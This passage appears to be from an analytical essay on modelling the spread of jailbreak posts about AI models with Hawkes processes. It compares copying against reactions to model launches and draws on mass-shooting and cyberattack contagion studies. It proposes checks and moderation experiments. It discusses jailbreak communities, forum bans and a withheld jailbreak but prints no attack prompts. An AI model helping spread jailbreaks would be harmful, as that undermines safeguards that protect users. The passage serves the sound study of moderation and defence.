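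Those results are encouraging, but Das and colleagues had advantages that a jailbreak researcher wouldn't have. They trained the method on 10,000 independent sequences of 250 crimes each, or 2.5 million events before the deletions, whereas there is only one history of jailbreak posts. They also knew how many crimes went unreported in each district, because Bogotá regularly surveys its residents. No comparable survey exists for jailbreaks, and they warn that if the reporting rate is unknown, the data may not determine the parameters at all.

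A rough correction for random loss needs only the share of posts in the record:

$$D = 1 + \frac{D_{\text{observed}} - 1}{p}$$

With an observed ratio of 3.4 and $p = 10\%$, this recovers the original ratio of 25, so $n = 0.8$. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the record contains 20% or 5% of posts, the estimate of $n$ becomes 0.72 or 0.86, which implies an average chain of 3.6 or 7 posts, respectively.

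The correction also magnifies any bunching from independent reactions to releases, so it can inflate $n$ further.

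## A study that could tell the two apart

The existing records are too patchy for a convincing estimate, so researchers would have to collect new data. They could check several busy public forums and Discord servers every hour and save each jailbreak post with its exact time, account name and text. They should also keep comments and unchanged reposts, and note any hours when the collection failed. Two years would be a sensible minimum, which would cover 24 major launches if there are 12 a year. The number of launches matters more than the number of posts because all the posts after one launch share the same outside cause.

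### Four models of the same posts

The study would fit four models to the first 16 months and use the last eight to compare them.

| Model | What can raise the rate of posting |
|---|---|
| Constant Poisson | Nothing |
| Release-driven Poisson | Releases |
| Hawkes with constant background | Earlier posts |
| Hawkes with release pulses | Releases and earlier posts |

The last model contains the other three as special cases, so it always fits the first 16 months at least as well as they do. It can still predict the held-out months worse than they do, because any chance patterns it has fitted will not repeat.

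Each model forecasts the posting rate at every moment from the posts recorded up to then, and its score is the log-likelihood of the actual posting times. A lead of 3 means the held-out posts were about 20 times as probable under the higher-scoring model.

| Best score on held-out months | Simplest interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Poisson | Neither launches nor earlier posts matter much | The record is small or has lost too many posts |
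| Release-driven Poisson | Most surges are separate reactions to launches | People copy, but the record misses most of the copies |
| Hawkes with constant background | People copy, and launches add little | News or other events missing from the list of releases drive the posts |
| Hawkes with release pulses | Both matter | The pulses have the wrong shape, and the copying term makes up for it |

How much the models differ in performance is more informative than which one performs best. The full model's improvement over the release-driven Poisson process shows how much earlier posts help once we know the release dates. Its improvement over the Hawkes process with a constant background shows how much the release dates help once we know the earlier posts.

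Counting the launches on which each model scores better is also safer than adding up the scores of hundreds of related posts. The held-out months would contain about eight launches. If the two models were equally good, the one named in advance would score better on at least seven of the eight only 3.5% of the time.

This comparison is unfair to the release-driven model if it gives every launch the same pulse. Suppose launches prompt 30 separate reactions on average, 35% of them on the first day, and nobody copies anyone. Some launches attract more interest than others, so let the expected number of reactions to a launch, its size, follow a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of 21. After a first day with five posts, the best forecast for the rest of the surge is 11 more. After a first day with 21 posts, it is 36 more. Early posts help to forecast later ones because they indicate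 how big the launch is. A Hawkes process could forecast better than a fixed pulse by using that information, even without any copying. Both release models should treat the size of each launch as unknown and update their estimate of it as posts arrive.

*A Dynamic Contagion Process* (Dassios and Zhao, 2011) provides a mathematical basis for such a model. In this process, the rate jumps when an outside shock arrives or an event occurs, and both kinds of jump can vary randomly in size. Dassios and Zhao applied it to credit risk, where a bad economy can cause defaults and one default can lead to others. In a jailbreak study, we would know when the shocks arrived but not how large they were.

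### Published vulnerabilities and cyberattacks

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* fitted a model of this type to the 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a database of publicly reported cyberattacks. It treated the publication of each software vulnerability in a US government database as an outside shock. The study fitted the model first without any vulnerabilities, then with three increasingly long lists of them.

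| Vulnerabilities in the model | Number published in 2021 | Estimated $n$ | Long-run attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.61 | 6.9 |
| Those named in the attack database | 128 | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| All those that attackers are known to have used | 175 | 0.56 | 7.0 |
| All those with a severity score above 5 | 17,829 | 0.36 | 7.0 |

With the longest list, the fitted values imply that vulnerabilities directly prompted about 29% of attacks, earlier attacks prompted 36%, and the remaining 35% came from the constant background.

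The study concludes that a model without outside events greatly overestimates contagion. This holds in its simulated example, where the true $n$ was 0.71 and the estimate was 0.69 with the outside events and 1.04 without them. The result for real attacks is harder to interpret, because almost all of the drop in the estimated $n$ came from adding thousands of vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited. The longest list has about 49 entries a day, so it is more like a measure of general activity than a set of dated shocks. If publications and reported attacks both fall at weekends, for example, that shared pattern could appear in the fit as an effect of publications on attacks. The estimated effect of one vulnerability is also very uncertain, since the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 12 times the lower end.

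A jailbreak study should avoid one of this study's tests, which compared the number of attacks in 2022 with the model's forecasts. All four fits imply about seven attacks a day, so a yearly total can't show whether $n$ is closer to 0.61 or 0.36. This is why the comparison above scores the exact times of posts.

### The dispute over mass shootings

Researchers have argued for a decade about whether mass shootings in the United States are contagious, using the same kind of model and fairly small datasets. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, studied 232 incidents from 2006 to 2013 in which at least four people were killed. They estimated that each incident led to an average of 0.28 more, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.56, and that the effect lasted 13 days on average. They based the background rate on a running average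 of the data, so it could account for slow changes.

Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, analysed the same 232 incidents and found no short-term contagion. They compared the real clusters with those in 500 sets of random dates.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this analysis had little chance of detecting contagion. It relied mainly on the share of killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. That share would be 69% if timing were random and 71% under the contagion model, a difference of about five incidents. The models differ more in how they distribute killings within those 14 days, because the contagion model predicts more in the first few days and fewer after about a week. A test that uses every date can detect this pattern.

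They then tested both models on 102 later killings, and the contagion model scored better by 11.6 points on AIC. A jailbreak study needs this kind of held-out test, but the rival model here assumed a constant rate, whereas the 2015 analysis had compared contagion with a varying rate. The result is therefore evidence against a constant rate, but it doesn't show that contagion explains the bunching better than a varying rate would.

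*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) reports much higher estimates. It fits the shape of the kernel to the data but keeps the background rate constant.

| List of shootings | Events | Estimated $n$ | Follow-ups within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
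| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

Boyd and Molyneux argue that the earlier model's exponential kernel fades too quickly to capture slow contagion. But a model with a constant background rate would also show apparent slow contagion if shootings became more common for other reasons. In the Mother Jones list, 40% of the shootings happened in the last five of about 21 years, and nearly all the shootings attributed to contagion came more than two weeks after their supposed trigger. Boyd and Molyneux suggest that future models use a background rate that varies over time.

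Other studies have found little or no contagion. Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, modelled shootings and news coverage together. According to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, they found that public mass shootings led to spikes in coverage but the spikes did not lead to more shootings. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing*, found some evidence of a subtle effect but no prominent one, according to *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*.

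That last study fitted its own model to 200 shootings and estimated that each shooting whose perpetrator survived led to an average of 0.34 shootings in which the perpetrator died at the scene. The 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.81, so the effect could be weak or very strong. The lower end is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks, because the model only allows values between 0 and 1 and the interval would lie above zero even if there were no contagion.

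### Checks to set up in advance

Researchers studying jailbreaks could avoid some of these disputes by fixing their choices before anyone looks at the posts. The list of releases matters most, because an analyst who searches for a cause after seeing a surge will usually find one. The list could simply include every model launch that a few named companies announce on their own websites. It should mark safeguard updates separately, since jailbreaks may have caused them.

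The analyst can use placebo dates to test whether releases matter. This means shifting all the release dates by the same number of weeks, wrapping any that run past the end of the record round to the start, and fitting the model again. The shift keeps the weekdays and nearly all the gaps between releases. A two-year record allows 103 shifts. If releases matter, the real dates should improve the forecasts more than almost all of the shifted ones. The test is weaker when releases are frequent, because many placebo dates then fall just after a real release. With 12 evenly spaced releases a year, 23% of days fall in the week after a release, compared with 62% in the summer of 2026.

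To test whether people copied each other, which placebo releases can't show, the analyst can simulate many records from the release-driven Poisson model, with launches of different sizes and no copying. The analyst then fits the full Hawkes model to each record. If these fits often produce an $n$ as high as the estimate from the real data, that estimate is not evidence of copying.

Prompt families provide another check, because a copied post should usually belong to the same family as the original, whereas a launch can set off posts from many families at once. Suppose a family makes up 5% of all posts, and a shared reaction to launches creates a false $n$ of 0.7. If launches affect every family equally, only about 0.035 of the 0.7 apparent follow-ups per post would be in the same family. An estimate of 0.4 within the family would be much better evidence of copying, although people may also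 revive the same prompt independently when a new model comes out.

The study should therefore fit each family separately and also estimate apparent copying between families. Most families are too small for a separate estimate of $n$, so they would have to share one value, or one for small families and one for large. Splitting events by type has also affected the debate about mass killings. King and Jacobson (2017), in *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings and found that the timing within categories such as family killings and public killings looked memoryless, as it would if earlier events had no influence.

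The last check is to simulate records with a known $n$ and damage them in the same way as the real one:

1. Simulate posts with release pulses and a true $n$ of 0, then 0.1, and so on up to 0.9, several hundred times each.
2. Remove posts to match the deletions, failed collections and private channels in the real record, and round the times if necessary.
3. Fit the full model to each damaged record.
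4. Keep every true $n$ for which the real estimate falls within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

The values that remain form a range for $n$. For example, if the fit to the real record gives 0.45, and that result is typical for true values from 0.3 to 0.7, the study should report that whole range. It should repeat the procedure with other kernels, pulse shapes and rates of loss, and report the widest range. This range may be too wide to be useful, but a single value would hide the uncertainty.

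### Closures, outages and a withheld jailbreak

Even a perfect forecast can't establish causation, so we also need cases in which something other than interest in jailbreaks prevented some posts or stopped people from seeing them.

*News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022) is a study of this kind. It used disasters around the world, which push shootings out of the evening news but have no obvious connection to American shooters, and found that coverage increased the number of later shootings. An earlier version estimated that the effect lasted four to ten days, while The Trace describes it as lasting up to a month. The argument fails if disasters affect potential shooters in some way other than by reducing news coverage of shootings.

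Three kinds of event could play a similar role for jailbreaks.

| Event | Prediction if people copy | Prediction if they react to releases | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum closes | Posts on other platforms fall, and later launches bring smaller surges there | Posts on other platforms stay the same | Former members move to those platforms |
| A platform goes down for hours | Posting restarts below its usual rate and recovers slowly | Posting returns to its usual rate at once | People save their posts until the platform is back |
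| Someone announces a jailbreak but withholds the prompt | Fewer posts follow than after a published jailbreak | The same number follow in both cases | People may withhold their most serious jailbreaks, or announce them around launches |

Reddit's ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 is an obvious case of a closure, but the earlier two-platform example shows how easily displaced users could hide its effect. Suppose Reddit and Discord each get one background post a day, with the same copying rates as in that example. Discord gets 2.2 posts a day in total. If Reddit disappears, Discord loses the copies that came from it and falls to 1.7 posts a day, a drop of 25%. But if a third of Reddit's background posts move to Discord, there is no drop. Account names could help identify people who moved, but many would probably choose new ones. X's ban on jailbreaking also took effect within a month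 of the closure, so the effects of the two bans would overlap.

Outages are more frequent and less likely to be a response to jailbreaks, but each one removes very few posts. If the earlier forum, with two posts a day and $n = 0.8$, had a 12-hour outage, its rate would restart at about 1.4 a day, and it would lose about three further posts as it recovered. The forum averages 20 posts in ten days, with a standard deviation of 17, so a loss of three would be too small to detect. The study would need a much busier platform or a very large number of outages.

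On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator reportedly announced a jailbreak but withheld the prompt, so readers could not copy it. If jailbreak posts increased anyway, the announcement might have encouraged people to search for jailbreaks of their own. Deleting copies of a prompt would not stop that kind of influence.

One such announcement is not enough to test this. It came eight days after the launch of Kimi K3 and three days before the deadline for releasing that model's weights, so posts could have increased because of either event. A useful comparison would need many withheld and published jailbreaks by equally well-known people, announced a similar number of days from a launch.

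### What removing a post would achieve

Moderators need to know how many posts a deletion prevents, and $n$ alone doesn't answer that. The earlier figure of four follow-ups prevented per deletion, for $n = 0.8$, assumes immediate deletion and no other source of the prompt. We can replace those assumptions with more realistic ones:

$$\text{follow-ups prevented} = \frac{n}{1-n}\; e^{-d/\tau}\,(1-q)(1-r)$$

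Here $d$ is the time before the deletion and $\tau$ is the average copying delay. The chance that a would-be copier finds the prompt elsewhere and posts it anyway is $q$. The chance that someone else independently posts the same prompt, replacing the deleted post, is $r$. The numbers below are invented, and $\tau$ is one day.

| Assumption added | Follow-ups prevented |
|---|---|
| Immediate deletion, no other source | 4.0 |
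| Deletion after 12 hours | 2.4 |
| Half of the remaining copiers find the prompt elsewhere ($q = 0.5$) | 1.2 |
| A 20% chance that someone else posts the same prompt ($r = 0.2$) | 1.0 |

Even this is optimistic, because someone who read the post before its deletion can still copy it afterwards. The answer also depends on $n$, which is uncertain. With the other assumptions unchanged, it is 0.4 follow-ups if $n$ is 0.6 and 1.4 if $n$ is 0.85. A Hawkes fit can help estimate $n$ and $\tau$, but posting times give almost no information about $q$ and $r$.

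*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* shows how much such a calculation can depend on assumptions. The second phase of its model simulates an insurer that can help five clients a day during a wave of attacks. Weakening the influence of earlier attacks made little difference to the ten-day total, while cutting the background rate by about a third kept the expected number of attacks within the insurer's capacity. But the effects of these measures were assumed rather than estimated from data, and newly published vulnerabilities were assumed to have no effect once the response began.

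An experiment would avoid most of these assumptions. Moderators of a busy forum can't review every post at once, so they could randomise the review order. They would then delete some jailbreak posts hours earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to the posts' content or the launch calendar. If the posts deleted early had fewer later copies across all the platforms in the record, the difference would directly measure the effect of faster deletion.
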